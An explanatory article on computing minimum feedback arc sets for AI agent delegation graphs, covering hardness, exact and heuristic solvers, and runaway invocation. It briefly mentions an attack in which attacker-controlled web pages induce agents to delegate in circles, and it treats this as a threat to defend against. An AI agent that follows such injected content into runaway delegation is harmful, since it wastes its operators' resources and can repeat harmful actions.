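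A proof of the unique games conjecture has now settled the question. It is one of 722 mathematical manuscripts, all written by an unreleased AI model, that OpenAI released in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, but according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of the three came with Lean code.

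The release also contains a more direct argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index that Fortnow had the AI model Claude compile, lists a proof that the vertex-removal version of the problem on directed graphs is NP-hard to approximate within any constant ratio. The proof relies on older hardness results instead of the unique games conjecture, and vertex splitting again extends the result to edges. So no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for feedback arc sets unless P = NP. References written before October 2026 usually add "assuming the unique games conjecture", which is no longer necessary.

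The best possible ratio must grow with the size of the graph, though perhaps much more slowly than log n log log n. Nobody appears to have determined exactly how fast it grows.

Some limits on feedback arc set algorithms in older references assume the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems always take exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the hypothesis, and it released the manuscript with a formalization in Lean (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). A disproof would force researchers to revisit some of those limits, but the results above do not depend on the hypothesis.

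### Keeping edges and removing edges

The edges left after removing a minimum feedback arc set form a maximum acyclic subgraph, the largest set of edges that contains no cycle. An exact solution to either problem gives an exact solution to the other, but the two problems are very different to approximate.

Keeping at least half the edges is easy. If we put the vertices in any order, each edge points either forward or backward, and we can remove the smaller group. The remaining edges all point the same way, so they can't form a cycle. For the software team, the order Planner, Researcher, Coder, Tester, Reviewer, Deployer has five forward edges and four backward ones, so this method keeps five of the nine.

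Now take a graph with 1,000 edges where removing ten would be enough. The best solution keeps 990. If the easy method keeps 500, it keeps slightly more than half as many as the best solution, a ratio of about 2. But it removes 500 edges instead of ten, a ratio of 50, which would be useless to an operator who cares about lost delegations. In general, if a graph has m edges and the minimum number of removals is k, a method that keeps at least half as many edges as the best solution may still remove up to (m + k)/2, which can be far more than any fixed multiple of k.

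Improving on one half is hard even when we count the edges kept instead of the edges cut. Guruswami and colleagues showed that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any constant fraction above one half is NP-hard, even for graphs where removing a tiny fraction of the edges would break every cycle. Because the conjecture has been proved, this result too depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Known algorithms improve on one half only slightly or only under special conditions. One guarantees a fraction of one half plus an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. Another guarantees 8/9 of the best possible number if each vertex touches at most three edges, incoming and outgoing combined. That guarantee doesn't cover the software team, where the Coder touches five.

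### Which easier graphs do agent systems resemble?

The hardness proofs use enormous, carefully constructed graphs. Much better algorithms exist for some simpler kinds of graph, and the delegation graphs of small agent systems are often one of these kinds. No survey of the shapes of real delegation graphs appears to have been published, so this comparison relies on common designs.

A planar graph can be drawn on paper without any arcs crossing. On planar graphs, an efficient algorithm finds the exact minimum feedback arc set, and the number of arcs in that set equals the largest number of cycles that share no arc. The graph built from the triangle isn't planar, and the two numbers differ there. Any two of its cycles share an internal arc, so the largest number of cycles that share no arc is one, but breaking all the cycles takes two cuts.

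When a coordinator exchanges work with several separate workers, the graph is a star, and when each agent in a hierarchy works only with its manager and its own subordinates, the graph is a tree. Both are planar. The software team's graph is also planar, because the Planner, Coder, Reviewer and Deployer form a ring, with the Researcher attached to the Planner and the Tester attached to the Coder. But a planar graph with n ≥ 3 vertices can connect at most 3n − 6 pairs, which is nine pairs for five vertices. If all five specialists in Malla and Siby's team could call one another, they would form ten connected pairs, so their graph would not be planar.

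Removing agents can be harder than removing links when the graph is planar. Ghorbani and Mnich give 12/5 as the best approximation ratio for removing vertices from a planar graph. Splitting the vertices would turn the task into removing edges, but the new graph may no longer be planar.

An efficient algorithm also finds the exact minimum for reducible flow graphs, which come from the study of computer programs. In such a graph, every route from the starting vertex into a given cycle first enters it at the same vertex. The software team meets this condition. Work starts at the Planner, which is the entry point for both of its cycles, and the other two cycles can only be entered through the Coder. If the Researcher could also send work directly to the Tester, the cycle between Coder and Tester would have two entrances and the graph would no longer be reducible. Pipelines with a few edges for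 sending work back are often reducible, but teams where users can start a job with any agent usually aren't.

A tournament is a directed graph with exactly one edge between every pair of vertices, like the results of a competition where everyone plays everyone once. Finding the minimum is still NP-hard, but efficient algorithms can get as close to it as one likes, though greater accuracy takes longer. Few agent teams are tournaments, because every pair of agents would need a delegation edge in one direction only.

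If every agent in a team can call every other, each pair has edges in both directions. When all edges have equal weight, the problem is trivial, because any order of the agents gives a minimum set with one cut per pair. Realistic weights make it hard again. Many permitted delegations may never be used and could have weights near zero, and a fully connected graph with some zero weights can represent any other graph. With five agents, however, there are only 120 orders to compare.

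Two results from 2026 cover broader classes of graphs, but they concern removing agents rather than the calls between them. A graph is quasi-transitive if, whenever A can call B and B can call C, A can also call C, or C can call A, or both. Ghorbani and Mnich found an efficient algorithm with an approximation ratio of 9/4 for these graphs. They used the fact that, when no two agents can call each other, every cycle in such a graph contains three agents that form a cycle of their own, so breaking every three-agent cycle breaks all the cycles.

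*A 2-Approximation for Directed Feedback Vertex Set* (Modak, 2026) improved the ratio to 2 with a randomized algorithm. Modak also achieved a ratio of 2 for locally semicomplete graphs, where two agents have an edge between them whenever a third agent can call both of them or both can call it. Breaking triangles is not enough in these graphs, because a long cycle may have no shortcuts.

Neither class suits a system with a central coordinator. If two workers each exchange jobs with the coordinator but not with each other, the graph meets neither definition. The software team's graph also meets neither, because the Coder can call both the Tester and the Reviewer, which have no edge between them, and the Planner can call the Coder but has no link to the Tester. The algorithms are also impractical. Modak's bound on the running time for quasi-transitive graphs grows roughly as n¹⁷, which for 20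 agents is over 10²² steps. Trying every possible choice of which agents to remove would be far quicker, since 20 agents allow only about a million choices.

A large agent system may also be easier to solve than its size suggests. Every cycle lies within one strongly connected component, so one can solve each component separately and add up the results. Modak's paper includes a proof of this for removing vertices, and it is also true for removing edges. If a company runs a thousand agents but most delegation goes one way, from general agents to specialists, the largest component might contain only ten. The general hardness results matter most for large, open networks where agents from many organisations can find and call one another, because a single component there could contain thousands of agents with no simple pattern to their links.

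## How would one compute a cut for a real agent graph?

An operator needs a list of delegation edges and a weight for each one to compute a cut. The software team has nine edges, and for now each has a weight of 1. Depth-first search and a greedy ordering rule produce a cut almost instantly, but it may not have the lowest total weight. Integer programming and dynamic programming take longer but find a cut that does. All of these methods are faster on small graphs, so splitting the graph first makes sense.

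### Splitting the graph

The graph can be split into its strongly connected components and each one cut separately, since no cycle runs between components. An agent's component consists of the agent itself and every other agent that it can reach and that can reach it. Standard algorithms find all the components in time proportional to the number of vertices and edges. A component with only one agent needs no cut unless the agent can call itself. In that case the self-edge must be removed, because removing other edges doesn't break the loop.

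Splitting helps some graphs much more than others. *Arcee* (Boehmer, George et al., 2024) describes a solver entered in the 2024 PACE contest, a yearly programming competition on hard computational problems. That year's task was to draw graphs with as few crossing lines as possible, and the solver turned each drawing into a weighted feedback arc set problem. In one group of test graphs, 92% had fewer than ten vertices in their largest component. In the other two groups, most graphs either didn't split at all or kept at least one large component.

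The software team is a single component, but the operator can still divide it into smaller problems. The Researcher exchanges work only with the Planner, so any simple cycle through the Researcher contains just those two agents. The same is true of the Tester, which exchanges work only with the Coder. The operator can treat each pair as a separate problem, which leaves the Planner, Coder, Reviewer and Deployer as a group of four.

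### Depth-first search

Depth-first search follows edges from the entry agent as far as it can, then backs up to the last agent that still has an untried edge. As it runs, it keeps track of the current path from the entry agent to the agent it is examining. This method removes every back edge, which is an edge that leads to an agent on that path.

In the software team, the search starts at the Planner and goes to the Researcher. The Researcher's only edge leads back to the Planner, so it is a back edge. The search returns to the Planner and continues to the Coder and then the Tester, whose edge to the Coder is also a back edge. From the Coder it moves on to the Reviewer, which has a back edge to the Coder, and finally to the Deployer, which has one to the Planner. The method therefore removes the four edges that send work back:

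- Researcher → Planner
- Tester → Coder
- Reviewer → Coder
- Deployer → Planner

This breaks every cycle because every cycle contains a back edge. The search reaches one of the cycle's agents first, and it explores everything reachable from that agent, including the rest of the cycle, before backing out of it. The agent is therefore still on the current path when the search gets to the cycle's edge back to that agent, so the edge is a back edge.

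The result is always a minimal set, because restoring any back edge would close a cycle with the path that led to it. The search also keeps the edge by which it first reached each agent, so work from the entry agent can still reach every agent it could before.

The result can still be far from minimum. Suppose agent A can call only B, B can call a hundred specialists, and each specialist can call A. Starting from A, the search removes a hundred edges, although removing the edge from A to B would be enough. The number of edges removed also depends on where the search starts. If the search of the software team starts at the Reviewer, it removes only three edges: Coder → Reviewer, Tester → Coder and Researcher → Planner. The method also ignores weights, so it may remove a valuable edge when removing a worthless one would be enough.

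### A greedy ordering rule

Another approach is to look for a good order of the agents and remove the edges that point backward. Some order always gives a lowest-weight cut. After any cut that breaks every cycle, the remaining edges have a topological order, so every edge that points backward in that order must be part of the cut. *Improved Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (2026) uses this to restate the problem as finding the order whose backward edges have the lowest total weight, which equals the weight of the lowest-weight cut.

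Eades, Lin and Smyth, in *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*, gave a simple rule for building an order from both ends. It keeps a front list and a back list, and repeats these steps until no agents are left:

1. If some agent has no outgoing edges, put it at the start of the back list.
2. Otherwise, if some agent has no incoming edges, put it at the end of the front list.
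3. Otherwise, find the agent whose outgoing edges most outnumber its incoming edges, and put it at the end of the front list.

After placing an agent, the rule deletes it and its edges from the graph. At the end it joins the two lists. The whole process takes linear time. On the software team it can go as follows:

| Agent placed | Reason | Front list | Back list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | two outgoing edges and one incoming | Reviewer | (empty) |
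| Deployer | no incoming edges left | Reviewer, Deployer | (empty) |
| Planner | two outgoing edges and one incoming | Reviewer, Deployer, Planner | (empty) |
| Researcher | no outgoing edges left | Reviewer, Deployer, Planner | Researcher |
| Coder | tied with the Tester | Reviewer, Deployer, Planner, Coder | Researcher |
| Tester | no outgoing edges left | Reviewer, Deployer, Planner, Coder | Tester, Researcher |

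The final order is Reviewer, Deployer, Planner, Coder, Tester, Researcher. Three edges point backward: Researcher → Planner, Tester → Coder and Coder → Reviewer.

The Planner and Researcher form a cycle, as do the Coder and Tester, and the Coder and Reviewer. These three cycles share no edges, so any cut must remove at least three edges. Four sets reach this minimum, since the operator can remove either edge between the Planner and Researcher and either edge between the Coder and Tester. All four include Coder → Reviewer, because it is the only edge that lies on two cycles.

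Removing that edge would leave the Reviewer with no work, so a weight of 1 is probably too low. If it has weight 3 and the others keep weight 1, the three-edge set weighs 5, while the four edges from depth-first search weigh 4. To check whether 4 is the minimum, we can use Boehmer and colleagues' weighted version of the argument about separate cycles. It takes a cycle, adds its smallest edge weight to a running total, subtracts that amount from each of its edges, and repeats with other cycles. No cut can weigh less than the total. Here the three pairs contribute 1 each. The edge from Coder to Reviewer then has weight 2 left, so the four-agent cycle contributes another 1. The total is 4, so 4 is the minimum.

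The greedy rule also works with weights if it compares total weights instead of numbers of edges. With these weights it also finds a set of weight 4, but it may cut Planner → Coder instead of Deployer → Planner. The two cuts count equally in the calculation, although cutting Planner → Coder stops the Planner from assigning features, while cutting Deployer → Planner only stops failed releases from starting a new plan. A method can account for this difference only if the weights reflect it.

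The greedy rule dates from 1993 and is still a common starting point. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) uses it as the first step in scoring how badly a set of causal claims conflict. Baharev and colleagues write that it removes at most m/2 − n/6 edges from a graph with n vertices and m edges. That limit can't be right for graphs where two agents can call each other. If six agents can all call one another, there are 30 edges and the formula gives 14, but each of the 15 pairs has to lose an edge. Two-way links are common among agents, so an operator shouldn't rely on this limit.

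### Integer programming

The linear program behind the approximation algorithm becomes an integer program if each x(e) must be either 1, meaning edge e is cut, or 0, meaning it is kept. The program still minimises the sum of w(e)x(e), where w(e) is the weight of edge e, and the values of x(e) around every cycle must still add up to at least 1. Solving it exactly gives a guaranteed minimum.

General-purpose solvers first solve the fractional version, which gives a lower limit on the answer. If that solution cuts an edge only partly, they try both cutting the edge and keeping it. They drop any case whose lower limit is no better than the best complete answer so far.

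The difficulty is that each cycle needs its own condition, and there may be far too many cycles to list. Baharev and colleagues therefore add cycles only as the solver needs them:

1. Find any feedback arc set with a quick heuristic.
2. For each edge in the set, find the shortest cycle that contains it, and add a condition for that cycle.
3. Solve the integer program with only these conditions. The answer can't weigh more than the true minimum, because a true minimum meets these conditions too.
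4. Stop if the answer weighs as much as the best feedback arc set found so far, or if removing its edges breaks every cycle. Either way, the solver has found a minimum.
5. Otherwise, find a quick feedback arc set for the cycles that are left, add a condition for the shortest cycle through each of its edges, and return to step 3.

Suppose we start with the three edges from the greedy rule, with all weights equal to 1. The shortest cycles through them are the three two-agent cycles, and the program needs three cuts to break those. That equals the size of the set we already have, which proves that three is the minimum, so the method stops without using the four-agent cycle.

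The method did the same on eleven older test graphs, mostly from chemical engineering. The largest had 109 vertices and 13,746 simple cycles, and the first batch of conditions was enough to prove that 12 cuts were the minimum.

Baharev and colleagues also built 24 harder graphs, with 100 to 120 vertices and 296 to 764 edges. Each had more than ten million simple cycles, and the minimum feedback arc sets had 58 to 210 edges. On a desktop computer with a commercial solver, the method finished 20 of the graphs in under a minute and the other four in 25 to 80 minutes. Size alone didn't predict the time. Of two graphs with 120 vertices, the one with 480 edges took 57 minutes and the one with 592 edges took just over a second.

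A different integer program uses a variable for each pair of agents to record which comes first, and conditions for every group of three to keep the order consistent. For 30 agents this means 435 variables and 8,120 conditions, however many cycles there are. Baharev and colleagues found the cycle version faster on sparse random graphs. The ordering version was faster on random tournaments, where every pair has one edge, with 33 or more vertices.

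*PACE Solver Description* (Jünger, Jünger and colleagues, 2024) combines the two versions. It uses ordering variables but leaves out pairs whose order makes no difference, and it adds conditions for cycles as they become necessary. The program won the exact category of the 2024 contest, solving 199 of the 200 graphs in about 5,682 seconds, an average of under half a minute each. Boehmer and colleagues' solver, which uses the cycle version, solved 152.

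### Dynamic programming

A search through every order of n agents has to check n! of them, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 agents. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by storing the best result for each group of agents.

Suppose the order begins with the agents in a group S, and the last of them is v. Any edge from v to another agent in S points backward. The weight of these edges depends only on which agents come before v, not on how they are arranged. If f(S) is the lowest backward weight among the agents in S, then

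f(S) = the minimum, over each agent v in S, of f(S without v) + w(v, S),

where w(v, S) is the total weight of the edges from v to the rest of S. The calculation starts with f = 0 for the empty group and works up to the group of all the agents. Recording which v gave each minimum makes it possible to recover the order, and with it the cut.

In the software team, the groups {Reviewer}, {Reviewer, Deployer} and {Reviewer, Deployer, Planner} all have f = 0, because their agents can be placed in the order listed with no backward edges. Adding the Coder raises f to 1, because its edge to the Reviewer points backward. The Tester and the Researcher each add 1 more, which brings f to 3. The full calculation covers 64 groups.

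Bentert, Fomin and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential-Time Approximation (Schemes) for Vertex-Ordering Problems*, give the running time as proportional to 2ⁿn². At a billion steps per second, this works out roughly as follows:

| Agents in the component | Groups | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33 thousand | under a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 1 million | under a second |
| 25 | 34 million | 20 seconds |
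| 30 | 1.1 billion | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 20 days |

Memory becomes a problem at about the same point as running time does. Storing one four-byte number for each group takes about 4 gigabytes for 30 agents and 4 terabytes for 40.

Dynamic programming takes about the same time however many edges there are, unlike trying every set of edges. It suits a small team where nearly every agent can call every other, since such a team has few agents but many cycles.

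Bentert and colleagues describe finding the exact minimum faster than 2ⁿ as a long-standing open problem. They beat 2ⁿ for answers as close to the minimum as one likes. Their basic algorithm splits the agents into two equal halves, choosing the split with the fewest edges from the second half back to the first, and then finds the best order within each half. The backward edges between the halves number at most the minimum, and so do those within them, so the result is at most twice the minimum. The running time grows roughly as 1.73ⁿ, given the speed of matrix multiplication they assumed. Repeated improvement brings the ratio closer to 1, but the running time then rises towards 2ⁿ. These approximations are of little use for a small team, because computing the exact answer is already quick.

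### When a few cuts are enough

A large graph may need only a few cuts, and fixed-parameter algorithms take advantage of this. Their running time can grow very quickly with the number of removals, k, but only polynomially with the size of the graph. *The PACE 2022 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge* (Großmann, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) lists algorithms that remove vertices and have running times that include a factor of 4ᵏ × k!. That factor is 384 for three removals, about 123,000 for five, and 3.8 trillion for ten. These figures are worst-case limits, but they suggest that the algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest.

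A simpler search often works better. It finds a short cycle, tries cutting each of the cycle's edges in turn, and repeats on whatever cycles remain. If ten cuts are enough and the search always finds a cycle with at most three edges, it has to try at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Boehmer and colleagues built a version of this search that was about as fast as their integer programs on the smaller contest graphs, but overall it solved 15 fewer graphs than their best solver.

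Whether a few cuts are enough depends heavily on how densely the agents are connected. Diamond, Kon and Raphael (2024), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs*, studied graphs with links placed at random and no two-way pairs. With n vertices, m edges and an average of d edges touching each vertex, they found that the minimum set is close to

m × (½ − ½√(ln n / d)).

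The formula comes from adjusting a proven lower bound to fit earlier experiments, so it is only a rule of thumb. For 30 agents and 150 links, d is 10 and the formula gives about 31 cuts, or a fifth of the links. As a random graph gets denser, the share of links to cut approaches one half. Real teams aren't random, and a team where most work flows in one direction should need far fewer cuts.

### Heuristics on larger graphs

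When the exact methods are too slow, the quality of the heuristic matters. Hecht and colleagues compared the greedy rule with their own method, TIGHT-CUT, which looks for edges that are provably safe to cut.

Suppose a cycle passes through edge e and shares no edges with any cycle that avoids e. We must cut at least one edge of this cycle. Every cycle through that edge also passes through e, so cutting e instead would break all the same cycles. If all edges have equal weight, some minimum set therefore contains e. In the software team, Coder → Reviewer passes this test, and so do the edges between the Planner and Researcher and between the Coder and Tester. This test alone is enough to find a minimum set for the team.

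If no edge passes, TIGHT-CUT's choice of which edge to cut is a guess. The version that Hecht and colleagues tested randomly deletes three edges, checks which edge then passes, and repeats this 20 times. It cuts the edge that passed most often.

They generated 77,700 weighted graphs with 100 to 500 vertices, built so that the minimum was known in advance:

| Result | TIGHT-CUT | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
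| Found the exact minimum | more than 50% of graphs | 8.8% of graphs |
| 95% of answers were within | 1.18 times the minimum | 1.96 times the minimum |
| Worst answers | under 2 times the minimum | about 5 times the minimum |
| Time | seconds to 3 minutes | under a second |

They also tested both methods on graphs of real electronic circuits. The exact minimum was known for 33 of these. TIGHT-CUT found it for 31 and returned a cut with one edge too many for the other two, while the greedy rule found it for only four. Three of those four were the smallest circuits in the collection, with 55 to 104 vertices. The greedy rule may therefore do well on small agent graphs, but an operator can usually compute the exact minimum for graphs that small.

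A heuristic's answer may not even be minimal. Arhire and Diac (2023), in *PACE Solver Description*, describe a solver that removes vertices and then restores any it did not need to remove, starting with the most recent. The same clean-up works for edges and adds almost no computing time.

For very large graphs, there may be no way to tell how close an answer is to the minimum. In *Rocket-crane algorithm for the Feedback Arc Set problem*, Bader, Ellis-Joyce and colleagues (2025) tried to order the neurons in a fly's brain so that as many connections as possible point forward. Their method first treats the neurons' positions as continuous numbers and adjusts them gradually, then improves the order with random changes. It reached a forward weight of 35,459,266, which is about 85% of the total and more than any competing method reached. The cut is the remaining 15%, a weight of roughly 6 million,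 and nobody has shown that this is the minimum.

### Which sizes are within reach?

Solver contests show roughly where exact methods begin to fail. In the 2022 PACE contest, programs had to find the smallest set of vertices whose removal breaks every cycle. The organisers left out every graph that their own exact solver could solve in under a second. With 30 minutes per graph, the winning program still solved 185 of 200, and the next two solved 165 and 152.

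Großmann and colleagues concluded that density is a good sign of difficulty. Their solver handled some real-world graphs with up to 500,000 edges in a few minutes, but it slowed drastically on denser graphs with only a few thousand edges. Similarly, Hecht and colleagues' exact solver failed to finish 902 of 1,869 random graphs within 30 minutes, yet it solved a circuit with 29,347 vertices and 98,793 edges in half an hour.

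Hecht and colleagues also suggest that exact solving becomes impractical once the minimum set reaches about 50 edges. This limit seems to reflect their software and test graphs more than the problem itself, since Baharev and colleagues solved most of their graphs in under a minute with minimum sets larger than that.

Based on these results, an operator could choose a method by the size of the largest component:

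| Largest component | Suitable method | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 agents | dynamic programming or an integer program | the exact minimum in about a second |
| 20 to 30 agents, densely linked | dynamic programming | the exact minimum in seconds or minutes |
| About 100 agents with a few links each | integer program | usually the exact minimum within a minute, sometimes over an hour |
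| Thousands of agents with a few links each | integer program, with TIGHT-CUT as a fallback | often the exact minimum, but no guarantee |
| Hundreds of agents or more, densely linked | heuristics | a valid cut of uncertain quality |

Most agent teams described in published research have fewer than ten agents, so NP-hardness is not a practical obstacle for them. An operator can use igraph's existing solver, though the R version uses the greedy rule unless the user selects the exact method.

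The result is still worth checking. Großmann and colleagues disqualified three programs from the exact category because each returned at least one answer that wasn't a minimum. Boehmer and colleagues found that rounding errors made solvers return wrong answers to the ordering program on some graphs with fewer than 100 vertices. A topological sort confirms that a cut breaks every cycle, but checking that the cut is a minimum requires a lower bound, such as the one from cycles that share no arcs.

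A lower bound is also useful when an exact solver runs out of time. If the solver has shown that at least 40 delegation edges must be cut and the best set so far has 43, an optimal set would spare at most three more edges. The operator can then decide whether those three edges are worth another hour of computing.

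## Does removing every cycle stop runaway delegation?

Removing every cycle from a delegation graph guarantees that no chain of delegations can go on forever. It doesn't limit how much work the agents do, because even a short chain can branch into a huge number of calls. It also isn't always necessary, since many cycles stop on their own. Loops outside the graph are unaffected.

### The limit on chain length

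If a delegation graph with n agents is acyclic, the agents can be listed in a topological order, where each agent delegates only to agents further down the list. No agent can then appear twice in a chain of invocations, so a chain has at most n invocations and n − 1 delegations.

In many graphs, the limit is lower and equals the number of agents on the longest path. Without the four edges that send work back, the software team's longest chain is Planner → Coder → Reviewer → Deployer, with four invocations.

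This guarantee holds however the agents behave, even if an attacker controls everything they read, as long as the system blocks the removed calls. In Malla and Siby's attack, one agent had to delegate back to another that was still waiting for an answer, which is impossible without a cycle.

### Runaway work without a cycle

Suppose 20 agents are in a fixed order, and each agent calls every later agent once whenever it is called. The last agent calls nobody, so calling it causes one invocation. Calling the 19th causes two, its own and the last agent's. Calling the 18th causes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the number doubles with each step towards the front. A single call to the first agent causes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 invocations. Half of these are invocations of the last agent, so if it sends an email each time, it sends 262,144 emails.

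No chain in this example has more than 20 invocations, and no agent calls the same agent twice in one invocation. The graph has no cycles, so its minimum feedback arc set is empty.

At about 17 cents a request, 524,288 invocations would cost about $90,000 even if each made only one request. That price is the average for a team that spent the money deliberately. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, the team of three ran about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and made 7.6 million model requests in 30 days for about $1.3 million.

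Real agents can also call the same agent repeatedly, so a loop can continue after the operator removes an edge. Suppose the operator removes Reviewer → Coder. The Coder can still call the Reviewer, read the rejection, revise the code and call the Reviewer again. Returned results add no edges, so the graph stays acyclic however often this happens. The loop now runs inside a single invocation of the Coder, and every call uses the remaining Coder → Reviewer edge.

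Removing every cycle therefore limits the total only if something also limits fan-out, the number of delegations that one invocation makes. If no invocation makes more than b delegations, the total is at most 1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹, which can still be large. Suppose the software team's four returning edges are removed and each agent may call each of its remaining contacts up to ten times. One request to the Planner can then lead to ten invocations each of the Researcher and the Coder, a hundred each of the Tester and the Reviewer, and a thousand of the Deployer, which could release the same faulty feature each time.

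Some products now encourage high fan-out. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison (2026) found that a Codex mode that "makes aggressive use of sub-agents" built a much better game than a rival model did from the same prompt. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires at least three agents running at once for part of the day. High fan-out is often useful, so a large number of calls doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

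Delegation without cycles can still produce surprising bills. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a developer who writes as rulestack describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived "teammates" used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about 106 million each. These totals don't show whether any teammates called one another in a circle, but 22 agents working for many hours could use that many tokens without doing so.

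A fault in how a system divides work can have a similar effect. In late June 2026, some Codex users found that one message exhausted their allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a combination of problems: automatic code reviews ran too often, faulty task splitting created extra subtasks, failed jobs kept retrying in the background, and the meter miscounted some usage. None of these problems requires a cycle between agents.

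Failures can also spread widely through an acyclic graph. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a system for banks that blocks every agent that depends, directly or indirectly, on an agent that fails its checks. They require the dependency graph to be acyclic, yet in their simulation of 17 agents with 15 dependencies, one failure blocked six other agents. The simulation only applies their blocking rule, so it isn't evidence of how often real failures spread, but it shows how far one agent's influence can reach without a cycle.

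Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real agent systems often contain cycles. They "unroll" these loops by treating each agent in each round as a separate vertex and capping the number of rounds. The resulting graph is acyclic, but it can still allow an enormous amount of work. Suppose a coder calls two reviewers, and each always sends the work back as a new job. Unrolled to 20 rounds, the graph has only 60 vertices, but the coder runs 2²⁰ − 1 times, or more than a million.

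### Cycles that die out

A cycle is harmless if the work tends to finish faster than it multiplies. To make this precise, let M be a table with one row and one column for each agent. The entry in row i and column j is the average number of times one invocation of agent i calls agent j.

M gives the expected number of invocations one step after the first. Multiplying M by itself gives the number after two steps, and so on, so the expected total comes from the sum

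I + M + M² + M³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, accounts for the first invocation. Whether the sum is finite depends on the spectral radius of M, which is the average factor by which the expected number of invocations grows or shrinks per step in the long run. Formally, it is the largest absolute value among M's eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Mv = λv for some non-zero vector v. If the spectral radius is below 1, the sum behaves like 1 + ½ + ¼ + … and is finite. If it is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite for any run that can reach the cycles responsible.

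Suppose a coder always calls one reviewer, who returns the work as a new coding job with probability 0.6. The expected number of coding jobs is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. Each leads to one review, so the expected total is 5 invocations.

Now suppose the coder always calls two reviewers, and each can return the work as a separate coding job. If each does so with probability 0.6, every coding job leads to an average of 1.2 more, and the expected total grows without limit. If the probability is 0.4, the average falls to 0.8, and the expected total is five coding jobs, including the first, and ten reviews.

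| Arrangement | New coding jobs per coding job | Spectral radius | Expected invocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, returns 60% | 0.6 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Two reviewers, each returns 60% | 1.2 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Two reviewers, each returns 40% | 0.8 | 0.89 | 15 |
| Two reviewers, but only one can return work (60%) | 0.6 | 0.77 | 7.5 |

The spectral radius is closer to 1 than the number of new coding jobs because it measures growth per step, and a full round takes two steps, from the coder to a reviewer and back.

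Some runs can stop even when the average is infinite. If the reviewers decide independently, the probability q that a run with two 60% reviewers eventually stops satisfies q = (0.4 + 0.6q)². The relevant solution is 4/9, so about 44% of runs end by themselves and 56% never do. An operator who tried the system twice would have about a 20% chance of seeing it finish both times.

Lowering the return probability from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the expected total finite without removing any edge. Better instructions for the coder might achieve this, and so might a reviewer that rejects work only for serious faults. Removing just one reviewer's edge back to the coder also works, reducing the expected total to 7.5, even though a feedback arc set needs two edges here because the coder's cycles with the two reviewers share no edges.

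In an acyclic graph with n agents, Mⁿ is zero because no chain has more than n invocations, so the spectral radius is also zero. Removing a feedback arc set therefore always brings the spectral radius below 1, but it is often more drastic than necessary. A low spectral radius doesn't guarantee a small total number of invocations, though. For the 20 agents in a fixed order, the spectral radius is zero but the total is 524,288.

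Finding the fewest edges whose removal brings the spectral radius below 1 is also NP-hard. If every agent calls each of its permitted contacts exactly once per invocation, any remaining cycle keeps the spectral radius at 1 or more, so bringing it below 1 requires removing a feedback arc set. The minimum feedback arc set problem is therefore a special case of this one. For a small team, a computer can still try every set of edges. People who study epidemics face a similar problem when choosing which contacts to remove from a network, because in many models an outbreak dies out if the spectral radius is low enough.

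The six-agent software team shows how suddenly a total can grow. Suppose each invocation of the Planner calls the Researcher and the Coder once, and each invocation of the Coder calls the Tester and the Reviewer once. The Researcher asks for a new plan 10% of the time. The Reviewer returns 30% of its jobs to the Coder and sends the rest to the Deployer, which reports a failed release to the Planner 10% of the time. These figures are invented, and the Tester's return rate varies:

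| Tester returns work to the Coder | Expected invocations | Expected calls to the Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| 60% of the time | 195 | 35 |
| 65% of the time | infinite | infinite |
| never (edge removed) | about 9 | 1.25 |

The expected total number of invocations becomes infinite at a return rate of about 62%. A team that works well on ordinary jobs could therefore run away on slightly harder ones. At a rate of 65%, removing Tester → Coder alone makes the total finite, whereas breaking all four cycles requires removing at least three edges. The choice of edge matters, because removing Deployer → Planner instead also makes the total finite but leaves about 84 expected invocations.

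The model assumes that the entries of M stay constant throughout a run. A reviewer may become less likely to reject work as it improves, in which case the model overestimates the total. It can also badly underestimate the total when some tasks can never succeed. If a reviewer rejects half of all versions on 95% of tasks and every version on the other 5%, the average return rate on first review is 52.5%. The model then predicts about two coding jobs per task, even though one task in twenty never ends.

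It also assumes that each returned item starts its own job. Many systems would instead wait for both reviewers and send the coder one combined list of changes. If each of the two reviewers returns work 60% of the time, another round happens with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The expected total is then 18.75 invocations instead of infinity, with the same graph and reviewers.

To use the model, an operator would have to estimate M from traces of past runs, and those estimates may not hold under attack. Malla and Siby's web pages, for instance, caused circular delegation that the agents' task doesn't normally require. A removed edge stays removed whatever the agents read, which is a good reason to prefer removing edges when outsiders can influence the agents and repeating the work would do serious harm.

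### Loops inside one agent

The delegation graph also leaves out loops that run inside a single agent. In Hou and colleagues' scan of open-source projects, these made up about half of the confirmed loops, and possibly more. Users have since reported similar loops in a widely used product.

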